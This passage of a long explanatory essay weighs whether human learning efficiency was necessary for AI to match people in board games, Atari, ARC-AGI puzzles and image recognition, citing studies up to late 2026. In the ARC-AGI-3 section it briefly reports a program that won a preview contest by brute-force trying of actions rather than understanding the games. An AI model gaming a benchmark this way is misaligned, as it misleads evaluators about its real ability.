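A network can play far better than that without search if it has enough data. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind had the chess program Stockfish score the possible moves in 10 million human games, which produced a training set of 15.3 billion scores. The largest network had 270 million parameters, over 40 times as many as Braun's. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that it reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2,895 on the site Lichess, which is grandmaster level. The network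 scores each legal move once, about 35 moves on average, so it stays within Dreyfus's limit of 100 positions. It runs on an ordinary digital computer and zeroes in without counting out. However, Stockfish had already done an enormous amount of counting out to label the data.

AlphaZero fell between the two styles. It searched about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, and won 155 games and lost 6 in their 1,000-game match. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe the match and call AlphaZero's selective search arguably more humanlike. This gives some support to Dreyfus's view that choosing what to examine matters a great deal, but not to his view that digital computers couldn't do it. Heavy search has also remained competitive. In April 2026 Stockfish was rated about 200 points above Leela Chess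 Zero, an open-source program of AlphaZero's type.

### Weak spots in superhuman programs

Self-play gives a program practice only against opponents that play as it does. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a second program to beat KataGo. It succeeded by letting KataGo form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger KataGo does not respond to until it is too late. People could learn this tactic and use it unaided to beat superhuman programs. KataGo still had the weakness even though it had by then received about 30 times as much training as in Wu's day. Later defences, such as training on positions of this kind, stopped the known attack but not newly trained attackers.

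The attack is reminiscent of Hut's remark that a person could beat every program after a few months of study. A person who lost to this trick would probably see through it after a game or two, whereas a program whose parameters no longer change can keep losing to it indefinitely. This gives the argument some support, because if "having the skill" means holding up against opponents who look for weaknesses, being able to learn from a few defeats may matter a lot. It doesn't save Hut's forecast, which was about beating people at Go, since AlphaGo had beaten Lee in a serious match. It also doesn't prove that slow learning caused the weakness, since a program that learned from fewer games could have blind spots too.

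The programs are also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, and Mitchell complained that AlphaGo couldn't even handle similar games with different rules. Her complaint is now weaker, because Wu varied the rules and board size during training and a single KataGo network learned to handle all the variations. But the network learned them through practice, while people can often adapt to a new variant straight away.

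### Scoring the four claims

For Go, the gap claim held. Even KataGo needed 84 times as many games as Lee had played, although the human figure leaves out what Lee learned from others. The persistence claim has also held up fairly well. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* asked in 2016 what it would take to build a professional-level program that learned from only 50,000 games, and none of the self-play programs described here comes close. Their designers were mostly trying to save computation, so this is weak evidence about what is possible. Forecasters have treated learning Go from a human number of games as a separate target.

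The claim that programs had to learn efficiently to play well was wrong, and Hut's forecast failed with it. Self-play, one of several substitutes for efficient learning, meant that programs didn't have to learn from few games. Go suits self-play unusually well because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and finish it in minutes or less.

Hut's prediction of the delay was wrong by about 80 years, but slow learning may still have caused a shorter delay. Computers beat the best human players at Go 19 years after they did so at chess, and a program that could have learned from 50,000 games would have needed much less hardware than AlphaGo did. Nobody knows how many years slow learning added, because the methods were improving at the same time as the hardware.

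Dreyfus's argument, which was about positions examined rather than practice games, held up about as well. Human players did examine far fewer positions than chess programs, and that gap lasted for decades, but programs beat the world champion without closing it. Dreyfus gave no date, so the 32 years between his paper and Deep Blue's victory don't count for or against him. He was wrong that significant progress would need a different kind of computer.

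## Did it hold for video games and new puzzles?

A program that plays Go usually starts with the rules. A program that plays a video game may get only the screen and the score, and has to find out what the objects do. People are very good at this, so video games are a favourite example of human learning efficiency. For well-known games, the argument failed in much the same way as it did for Go. It looked stronger for unfamiliar games until 2026, when language models learned to work out simple ones in about as few moves as people.

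### The Frostbite Challenge

In the Atari game Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must get inside before time runs out. Brenden Lake and three colleagues used it as a test case in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They looked at DQN, a neural network from DeepMind published in 2015. It receives the pixels and the score, and learns to estimate how many points each action will eventually bring. It doesn't predict what will happen on the screen.

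DQN trained on 200 million frames of Frostbite, or about 924 hours of play, and went over each frame about eight more times. It still scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours. By the time the paper came out, improved versions had reached 83% and then 96% of the tester's score, but they learned far less efficiently than a human. After two hours of play, one of them was still below 3.5% of the tester's score, and random play gets about 1.5%.

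DQN did unusually badly at Frostbite. It reached at least three-quarters of the tester's score on 29 of the 49 games it played. But people do learn Frostbite fast. Two of the paper's authors watched an expert play for two minutes and then matched the tester's score after at most 20 minutes of practice. That trial was informal, but for *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recorded people learning several Atari games and found that they played well within minutes.

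Lake and colleagues thought people learn quickly because they build a model of how the game works, whereas DQN learns which actions tend to raise the score on which screens. A person who understands Frostbite can immediately try for the lowest possible score, or try to finish each level at the last second, but DQN would have to train again. The paper lists things that help people build such models, many of them present in infancy. Babies expect objects to persist and to be solid. A child watching someone else play assumes the character wants something, and can infer from this which objects are good or bad.

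The paper also discusses the objection that people, unlike DQN, bring prior knowledge to the game. Dubey and colleagues later tested this objection.

The paper didn't predict a long wait for better AI, though its Frostbite numbers are easy to use as evidence that AI has a long way to go. It argued that machines would need new ingredients to learn as people do, and predicted that future neural networks would have some of them. It also called it "perfectly reasonable" to build AI without imitating people, and said the article had little bearing on that work. So the paper claimed that people learn more efficiently than machines, but it called new ingredients necessary only for human-like learning, not for AI in general.

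### Learning Atari in two hours

A few years later, researchers turned the human practice time into a limit for programs. The Atari 100k test, which Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2019, allows 100,000 actions per game. Each action lasts four frames and the games run at 60 frames a second, which makes about one hour and 51 minutes of play. The program starts from scratch on each of 26 games. The score for a game is

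(program's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

so 0 is random play and 1 matches the professional tester.

Several programs have a mean score above 1 on this test, and the table below shows three. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) described EfficientZero, *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) described BBF, and *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) described the program of the same name.

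| Program | Year | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 |

The mean scores make the programs look better than they are. A program that scored 20 on one game and 0.5 on the other 25 would have a mean of 1.25 despite losing to the tester on those 25. EfficientZero V2 beats the tester on only 15 of the 26 games, and it loses on Frostbite. Kaiser and colleagues also picked games that existing programs could learn, so the test leaves out some of the hardest ones, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the player may go a long time without scoring.

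Still, in nine years, the amount of play a program needed to reach the tester's level on a typical game in this set fell to about one five-hundredth of the amount DQN had. On those 15 games, a program that began knowing nothing did better after two hours than an adult who had practised for about as long. However, a comparison at two hours leaves out the early stage of learning, when people are strongest. Tsividis and colleagues' players were playing well after a few minutes, when a program like this has barely begun to learn.

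### Practising in imagination

EfficientZero gets so much out of two hours by learning a model of the game and practising with that. It works roughly like this:

1. One network turns the last few frames into a compact list of numbers, which stands for the current state of the game.
2. A second network takes that state and a possible action, and predicts the next state and any points.
3. A third estimates which actions look promising and how many points will follow in the long run.
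4. Before acting, the program tries out many sequences of actions inside its model and chooses the action that comes out best. AlphaGo Zero searched in a similar way, but it had the real rules of Go.
5. After acting, the program compares the state it predicted with its reading of the real next frame, and adjusts the networks.
6. It also goes back over old frames and searches again from them with its improved model, so the same two hours keep providing new lessons.

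Step 5 matters a great deal because a game may award points only occasionally, but the program can use every frame to check whether it correctly predicted the effect of its action.

BBF does well without planning ahead. It uses a larger network than earlier programs of its type and makes eight training updates for every action. This much training on so little data would normally make a network fit its early experience too closely and stop learning, so BBF resets part of the network from time to time. Both approaches use extra computation to make up for a lack of data.

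The learned models fit Lake and colleagues' idea that model-building is what makes learning fast, but they contain much less than a person's model. EfficientZero has no built-in assumption that objects are solid or that a key opens a door, and it has to learn each game separately.

### Learning with no limit on practice

Programs with no limit on practice had already outscored the tester. Agent57, which DeepMind announced in 2020, was the first to do so on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of continuous play. Two years later, in *Human-level Atari 200x Faster*, Kapturowski and colleagues cut this about 200-fold to 390 million frames, or roughly 75 days. That is still about 900 times the tester's two hours.

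The result was similar in StarCraft II, a war game in which players manage an economy and an army in real time. DeepMind's AlphaStar first imitated human games and then played against other versions of itself. In a match shown in January 2019, it beat a professional 5–0. Each version used in the match had experienced up to 200 years of play in 14 days of training. By October a later version ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official server.

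Dreamer 4 took practice in imagination much further. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a model of the game Minecraft on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. The program then practised only inside that model until it was tested in the real game. It found diamonds, which takes a sequence of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, in only 0.7% of attempts. Measured by hours of recorded play, it was far more efficient than AlphaStar, and it needed no practice of its own in the real game. But it also depended on people who already knew how to play, so there isn't one number for how much experience it needed.

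Agent57 and AlphaStar show that a slow learner can become very good at games that a computer can run quickly, which refutes the necessity claim for those games.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet largely accepted this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) and based his definition of intelligence on it. He argued that skill at a particular task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, the amount of experience it has had and the difficulty of generalising from that experience.

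ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, uses a related definition of AGI. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) defines it as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The necessity claim is true on this definition, because a system that learns less efficiently than a person isn't AGI, whatever it can do. But such a system might still be able to do most people's jobs, so the definition can't support a forecast about work.

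Each puzzle in Chollet's first test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow the same hidden rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, and the puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects and counting, so knowledge of the world should help very little.

AI models did poorly on Chollet's puzzles for about five years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a summary by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but not on the hidden test puzzles. Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

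The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has harder puzzles of the same kind. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual contest, where systems run offline on limited hardware, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

### How ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of allowed actions. Nobody explains the rules, the goal or what the shapes represent. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people on the 135 games, all of which people can solve.

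The test measures action efficiency. Under the rules at launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best human tester among those playing for the first time, and a player who finished the level scored

(baseline moves / player's moves)²

with a maximum of 1. Someone who took twice as many moves as the baseline therefore scored 25% on that level, and someone who took three times as many scored 11%. An unfinished level scored nothing, later levels counted for more, and a run ended if it took more than five times as many moves as the human baseline. A low score can mean slow learning, unfinished games or both.

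Counting moves ruled out one way of winning without understanding the game. Scarfe, who interviewed the team at the AI company Tufa Labs, describes a program that had won the preview contest by brute force, trying any action that changed the picture. Its performance collapsed once the organisers began to score efficiency.

The human baseline is also demanding. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A model that scores 50% therefore does about as well as the average tester, even though the chart puts "human" at 100%.

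### From 0.5% to 100% in nine months

The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched, and that the test's creators took this as a sign of how far AI was from human adaptability. As late as July, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% "scandalous" for a model that could refute mathematical conjectures.

The table gives scores on ARC Prize's unpublished games. The March and July figures for the best model at launch and for GPT-5.6 Sol come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The July figure for Opus 5 comes from The Decoder, the September figures from ARC Prize, and the 4 December figures from Faisal.

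| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize noticed that it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. Astra learned rules it could reason about from a few moves of play, whereas EfficientZero needs thousands of frames to adjust its networks.

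Smaller models have shown this ability too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that ran an open model, compressed to fit on a single graphics processor, with no internet access. The system tested guesses about the rules with short batches of actions, then saved the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files it could read later. It wasn't trained on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won this part of the contest with 72.56%, and that nobody has yet claimed its $700,000 grand prize.

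### The dispute over setups

A language model plays a game through a harness, the software that shows it the screen, sends its moves to the game and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize chose a harness with no special features, which makes models easier to compare and their weaknesses easier to see.

In July OpenAI objected that this harness made its models lose information. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises a long history instead of cutting it. With both on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and used a sixth as many output tokens.

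This makes earlier diagnoses of the models less certain. In the spring, ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found three recurring kinds of reasoning error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Both models scored below 1%. OpenAI saw similar confusion in Sol and traced much of it to the harness.

Chollet replied that settings are fair if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. According to The Decoder, he accepted that different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but thought this tolerable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize then tested Astra with both its standard harness and the provider's setup, or "provider adapter". By then, the standard harness let a model carry forward notes of its own choosing. The provider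 adapter also preserved the model's reasoning state and summarised long histories.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the widely shared comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol mixed the two setups. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI used the 99.9% figure to declare the start of the AGI era, but ARC Prize said it wasn't claiming AGI. OpenAI also revised five of its published metrics after the launch, but the two ARC-AGI-3 scores came from ARC Prize's own runs.

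Constantin also reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's setup with its reasoning turned off, far above its best score in the standard setup. With reasoning off, Astra had little private thinking to preserve, so much of the benefit probably came from a better record of the game. The prize for the best paper in the 2026 contest went to a similar idea, which gives the model a complete history of its observations and actions and lets it search that history with code.

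Other harnesses give the model more help. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. This raised Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without changing its parameters. Part of the gain came from replaying low-scoring games at a higher model setting and keeping the better score, a second attempt that a person playing a game for the first time doesn't get.

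The provider's setup is fairer for judging how fast models learn, because human testers also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The standard setup matters more for ranking companies. The broad result is the same with either setup, because all three standard scores from December are above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, although that estimate comes from a different set of games.

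### From scratch and after pretraining

Astra learned the games in a few moves, but only after pretraining on more text than anyone could read. Programs without that pretraining have done much worse on Chollet's puzzles. CompressARC, which trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve, got 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles, with the answers to the test puzzles hidden. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde regards ARC-AGI-1 as still unsolved for learners that use little data. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 by December 2026. A network trained from scratch has no pretraining on text, but it may still train on a large number of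 generated puzzles.

| Claim | Learning from scratch | Learning a new game after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | True, and still true in the first minutes of play | True until mid-2026, now false for ARC-AGI-3's games |
| Persistence | Partly wrong | Wrong for these games |
| Necessity | Wrong | True, because the test scores efficiency |
| Delay | Wrong for Atari, open for new puzzles | About five years for ARC-AGI-1, under six months for ARC-AGI-3 |

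The argument failed for different reasons on Atari and ARC-AGI-3. On Atari, it failed mainly because slow learners could still play well, as Agent57 did four years after the Frostbite paper. Slow learners can't do well on ARC-AGI-3, where a player that needs thousands of moves gets almost no points. The argument failed there because models became efficient, at least by the number of moves.

The five-year wait for ARC-AGI-1 is the best evidence here that inefficient learning can hold machines back. Language models hardly improved on the test between 2020 and 2024, even though they grew enormously. The wait for ARC-AGI-3 was much shorter, partly because the methods that solved the earlier tests already existed. Both waits also reflect ARC Prize's practice of designing each test around something current models do badly. A score near zero at launch is therefore expected and is weak evidence of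 a long delay. ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027, will measure the ability to invent new ideas.

It is less clear how far the 2026 result extends beyond these games. They are small and wait for the player to move, and 25 of them are public, so developers knew what sort of game to expect. OpenAI cites Sol's win in a daily challenge of Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. It is a commercial game, but it is also a sequel and lets players take as long as they like. Patel's point that people master new video games faster than AI may well still hold for fast-paced games that take many hours to learn.

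## Did it hold for recognising images?

A program can generate its own practice games, but people have to supply it with pictures and, usually, label them. A shortage of examples therefore looked like a more serious obstacle for vision than for games. Networks did need an enormous number of examples, but they became good at naming objects anyway, because the pictures were available on the internet.

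### The bias/variance dilemma

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) gave the efficiency argument an early mathematical form in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. They thought a network could not learn a hard perceptual task, such as reading any legible handwritten character, from a training set of reasonable size.

Their reasoning splits a learner's error in two. Suppose many copies of the same learner each train on a different random set of examples and then predict the same quantity. Bias is the distance between their average prediction and the right answer. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their own average. Then

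average squared error = bias² + variance

If the right answer is 5 and three learners predict 4, 6 and 8, their average is 6, so the bias is 1. The variance is 8/3, and the average squared error is 1 + 8/3, or 11/3.

A learner that assumes a straight line separates two categories needs few examples to place the line, so its variance is low. But if the real boundary is curved, its bias stays high however many examples it gets. A flexible network can fit almost any boundary, so its bias is low. But with few examples, it also fits the random quirks of those examples, so its variance is high, meaning that a different sample would have produced a very different network.

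More examples reduce the variance, and theorems guaranteed that a flexible network would eventually do as well as possible if it grew along with its training set. But Geman and colleagues argued that for general character recognition, a large enough training set "exists only in theory". They thought faster computers wouldn't help, because the problem was a shortage of examples.

They knew that people learn quickly, and mentioned that children often memorise a word after hearing it once or twice. They thought a machine could do something similar only if its designers built in the right assumptions, including much of the ability to sort things into categories. To illustrate this, they used a simple program that classifies a handwritten digit by finding the most similar known digits. When they replaced its pixel-by-pixel comparison with one that ignored shifts and tolerated small distortions,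 the program did much better and beat a small neural network.

In this version of the efficiency argument, Geman and colleagues explicitly claimed that learning such abilities from examples was "for all practical matters, not feasible", so a machine would need built-in knowledge to learn them from fewer. They gave no date.

### What large training sets did

Twenty years later, the training sets existed. One was ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a large convolutional network on it, and such networks soon became the leading method for recognising images.

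*How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (Orhan, 2021) reports that a later network, trained on all the labels, had the right category among its top five guesses for 94.5% of the photographs. Two people who took a version of the test scored 94.9% and 88.0%. They had 13 labelled pictures per category to study, while the network had about 1,300. But the people had also seen things like dogs and teapots all their lives, which the label count leaves out.

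Geman and colleagues were right that flexible networks would need a great many examples, but wrong that nobody could supply them. They were partly right about built-in assumptions. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over a picture, which builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears, but nobody had to build in the categories. Later, vision transformers used even fewer built-in assumptions, cutting a picture into patches and learning how the patches relate.

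The theory needed revising too. On the classical view, enlarging a network past some point should increase its error, because variance grows. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin and colleagues (2018) showed that error does rise as a model approaches the size at which it can just fit every training example exactly, but falls again as the model grows beyond that size. They named this pattern double descent.

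Researchers still dispute the details. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) mentions work that doubts whether double descent is inherent to deep learning. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that a model's error can fall while its variance is still rising, as long as bias falls faster. The equation above holds either way, and the mistake was to assume that a very flexible network must have high variance. But double descent describes what happens when a network grows and its training set stays the same, so it doesn't show that networks can learn from as few examples as a child needs.

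### Learning a character from one drawing

Once networks had succeeded with large training sets, critics turned to small ones. One-shot learning means learning a new category from a single example. A person who has seen one Segway, for instance, can recognise others. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) tested this in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The learner sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, so random guessing is wrong 95% of the time.

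Their own program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), treats a character as a set of instructions for a pen:

1. It first studies 30 other alphabets, including recordings of the pen's movements. From these it learns common short movements, how they combine into strokes, how strokes join up and how much handwriting varies.
2. Given one drawing of a new character, it searches for sequences of strokes that could have produced it and keeps the most likely ones.
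3. It adjusts those sequences to fit each of the 20 candidates, within the normal variation of handwriting.
4. It picks the candidate that they explain best.

BPL had an error rate of 3.3% and people had one of 4.5%, though the people answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. An ordinary convolutional network got 13.5% wrong, and one designed for one-shot learning got 8.0% wrong. BPL's error rate rose to 14.0% when the researchers allowed it only one stroke per character, so composing characters from parts mattered a lot. BPL could also draw new examples of a character, and judges trying to tell them from human drawings were right only 52% of the time.

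Lake and colleagues concluded that people were still "far better than machines" at learning new concepts, and said deep learning needed especially large amounts of data. They thought three principles would be critical for narrowing the gap: building concepts from parts, modelling how things are produced and using experience with related concepts. But they expected that neural networks might narrow it by adopting these principles, and they did not predict a long delay.

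Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) reviewed the results up to then in *The Omniglot challenge* and found real progress, but much of it was on easier versions of the task. Many researchers had mixed characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart, and had added rotated copies of the training characters as new characters. The prototypical network, a popular type of model, had an error rate of 4.0% on such a version and 13.7% on the original. Nobody had built a single new model for all five Omniglot tasks, which include drawing new examples and inventing new characters.

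Two years later, *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) described a network that compares two drawings part by part. The network beat both BPL and people on the original task. The table shows error rates on that task after training on 30 alphabets or only five, which is closer to the number most people know.

| Learner | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% |
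| Ordinary convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Polis and Ilin's network | 2.5% | 21% |
| The same network, with rotated copies | 1.75% | 4.9% |

With five alphabets and no rotated copies, the network made five times as many errors as BPL. Adding rotated copies nearly closed that gap without any new drawings, but Lake and colleagues object that they give a network practice with far more characters than most people learn. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) describes a program with no training on other alphabets. It classifies characters well and draws new ones, but falls short of BPL in some respects.

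Networks got better at one-shot learning largely by practising it. Irie and Lake (2024) explain the method, called metalearning, in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*. The network trains on many small classification tasks instead of one large one. Each task has a few examples of different characters, and the labels can change every time. Memorising the labels is useless, so training rewards the network for learning quickly from each task's examples. Irie and Lake write that this challenges the classic sceptical arguments without changing the basic design of networks. They also knew of no case where metalearning had succeeded with the kind and amount of experience that a child gets.

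### Naming objects without new labels

Pretraining on pictures and text let a network recognise many objects without new labels. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, trained on 400 million pictures from the internet with accompanying text. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and training makes the lists more alike for matching pairs than for mismatched ones. To name an object, CLIP compares its picture with descriptions such as "a photo of a Segway" and picks the closest. It classified ImageNet photographs about as well as a standard network trained on all 1.3 million ImageNet labels, without using any of them.

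Later models go further. DeepMind's Flamingo, from 2022, could learn a visual task from a few example pictures in its input. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether speech in a video referred to something visible. On a sample of 1,500 frames, 88% of Gemini's positive judgements matched people's, and it found 84% of the cases people had marked.

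Such models may need no new labels for a Segway, but only because they have already trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, say that pretraining can give networks the assumptions they need to learn from a few examples, which researchers had thought required explicit symbols and rules. Geman and colleagues had expected designers to supply these assumptions, but the networks learned them from data. Griffiths and colleagues still consider the amount of data the networks need a weakness.

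### Training on a child's view

It is harder to say whether these models have seen more than a child has. The best vision network in Frank and colleagues' study had trained on about 1.7 billion internet images. A child awake for 4,000 hours a year would need 118 years to see that many at one image a second, or 24 years at five a second. A child's images are also far more repetitive. A more direct test is to train networks on video that resembles what people see.

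Orhan's 2021 study used 1,301 hours of such video, about half of it from feature films and the rest from head-mounted cameras. The networks learned from the video without labels and then got 13 labelled ImageNet pictures per category, as the human participants had. The best network scored 43.7%. Orhan extended the trend to 90%, taken as a low estimate of human performance, and calculated that the networks would need about a million years of video with one training method and over a billion with another. With twice as many labels, the estimates fell to 6,400 years and 2.3 million years.

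Two years later, *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (Orhan, 2023) put the estimate at 20,000 hours of video. That is 2.3 years of continuous footage, or about five years of a child's waking time. Orhan trained networks of different sizes on up to nearly 5,000 hours of video and varied the image resolution. He projected that a network four times as large as the largest one tested would reach 93.6% with 20,000 hours of video and four times as many pixels. But this projection relies on the doubled labels, and it drops to 83.5% with 13 labels per category. The best network Orhan trained scored 71.4% with the doubled labels and 59.8% with 13 per category. Because the estimates change this much with the assumptions, they are weak evidence for either side.

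Other researchers have tested whether a network can learn words from a child's experience. In 2024 Vong and colleagues trained a network of CLIP's type on 61 hours of video from one child's head camera, as *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes. The network learned to match words with objects, even in photographs from outside the video. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), Vong and Lake used about seven times as much data, from three children, and got the same result, although accuracy varied from child to child.

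Frank and colleagues had 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. Their models had to choose which of four photographs matched a word, so guessing would score 25%. The model whose vision network was trained on internet images scored 81.6%, far higher than those whose vision networks were trained only on the children's video. All the vision networks could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, so the difficulty was probably learning from the cluttered scenes in the video. Only about a tenth of the frames came with speech about something visible, and training on those alone raised the best score to 88.8%.

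By their first birthday, children have had more hours of experience than these models, yet they recognise few of the test words. During the second year, their vocabulary grows much more steeply than the models' scores do with extra data. Per hour of experience, one model does better than a one-year-old, but its vision had already been trained on 1.7 billion internet images.

For more basic parts of vision, networks can now learn a lot from as much data as a child gets. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of children's video, or about three months of waking life. The network is given one frame and a tenth of another from less than half a second later, and has to predict the rest of the later frame. To do this well, it must learn which parts of a scene move together. Once it is trained, the researchers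 can shift a small patch of an object and see what else the network predicts will move with it, which reveals the object's outline.

This network, trained without any labels, came close to leading systems trained with labels at tracking motion and separating objects. It was also over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away, using a pair of images like those from two eyes. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most of the tests, none of which required naming anything.

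One remaining difference is that most networks go over their training frames many times in random order, which a child can't do. This may matter less than it seems. Yang and Ren (2025) trained a network on such video in a single pass, in order, with a small memory of earlier frames. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that their results could compete with ordinary training, although their work covered only vision, not words.

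### Distorted pictures

Children do especially well with distorted pictures. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) compared 146 children aged 4 to 15 with adults and neural networks. Networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures were nearly perfect on clear photographs but poor on distorted ones. Networks trained on much larger sets reached human level. Young children were already robust after relatively little visual experience, so practice with distorted pictures is unlikely to be the main reason for their robustness.

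Orhan's 2023 study found a large gap between people and networks in image recognition too. People scored 72.3% on distorted pictures, while the best network trained on human-like video scored 28.0%, or 39.0% with extra labels. Orhan projected that a network would need 14 years of non-stop video, 25 times as many parameters and the extra labels to reach about 70%.

### Labels and total experience

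The claim that networks need more labelled examples than people was true of networks trained from scratch, which used about 100 times as many labels per category as people did on ImageNet. The claim that this gap would persist was wrong, because nine years after Krizhevsky's success, CLIP matched such a network without using any ImageNet labels. Metalearning also brought networks to human level on Omniglot's original classification task, though they needed more alphabets or rotated copies of characters.

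Measured by total visual experience, people still need less than machines to learn to name objects and to cope with distorted pictures. Aw and colleagues' results suggest that the gap is small or absent for depth and motion, although they compared their network with other programs, not with children. The claim that the gap would persist is therefore partly right, more than 30 years after Geman and colleagues' paper.

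The necessity claim failed on either count. Networks learned to name everyday objects about as accurately as people, but they needed far more data. The claim may still hold for rare objects that look unlike anything in the pretraining pictures, because the internet doesn't have enough pictures of them to make up for slow learning.

Geman and colleagues were wrong to conclude that learning such skills from examples was infeasible, but the shortage they identified was real. Researchers were already using neural networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, 23 years before Krizhevsky's network. Part of that delay was probably due to the need for large collections of labelled images and faster computers to process them.

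## Did it hold for transcribing speech?

Speech recognition produced the most exact version of the efficiency argument. In 2003 a researcher calculated that a machine would need several lifetimes of speech or more to match a human listener. Machines have since matched people on many kinds of English speech. Some used as much data as he expected, but a few did well on narrower tests with less speech than a ten-year-old has heard.

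### Moore's calculation

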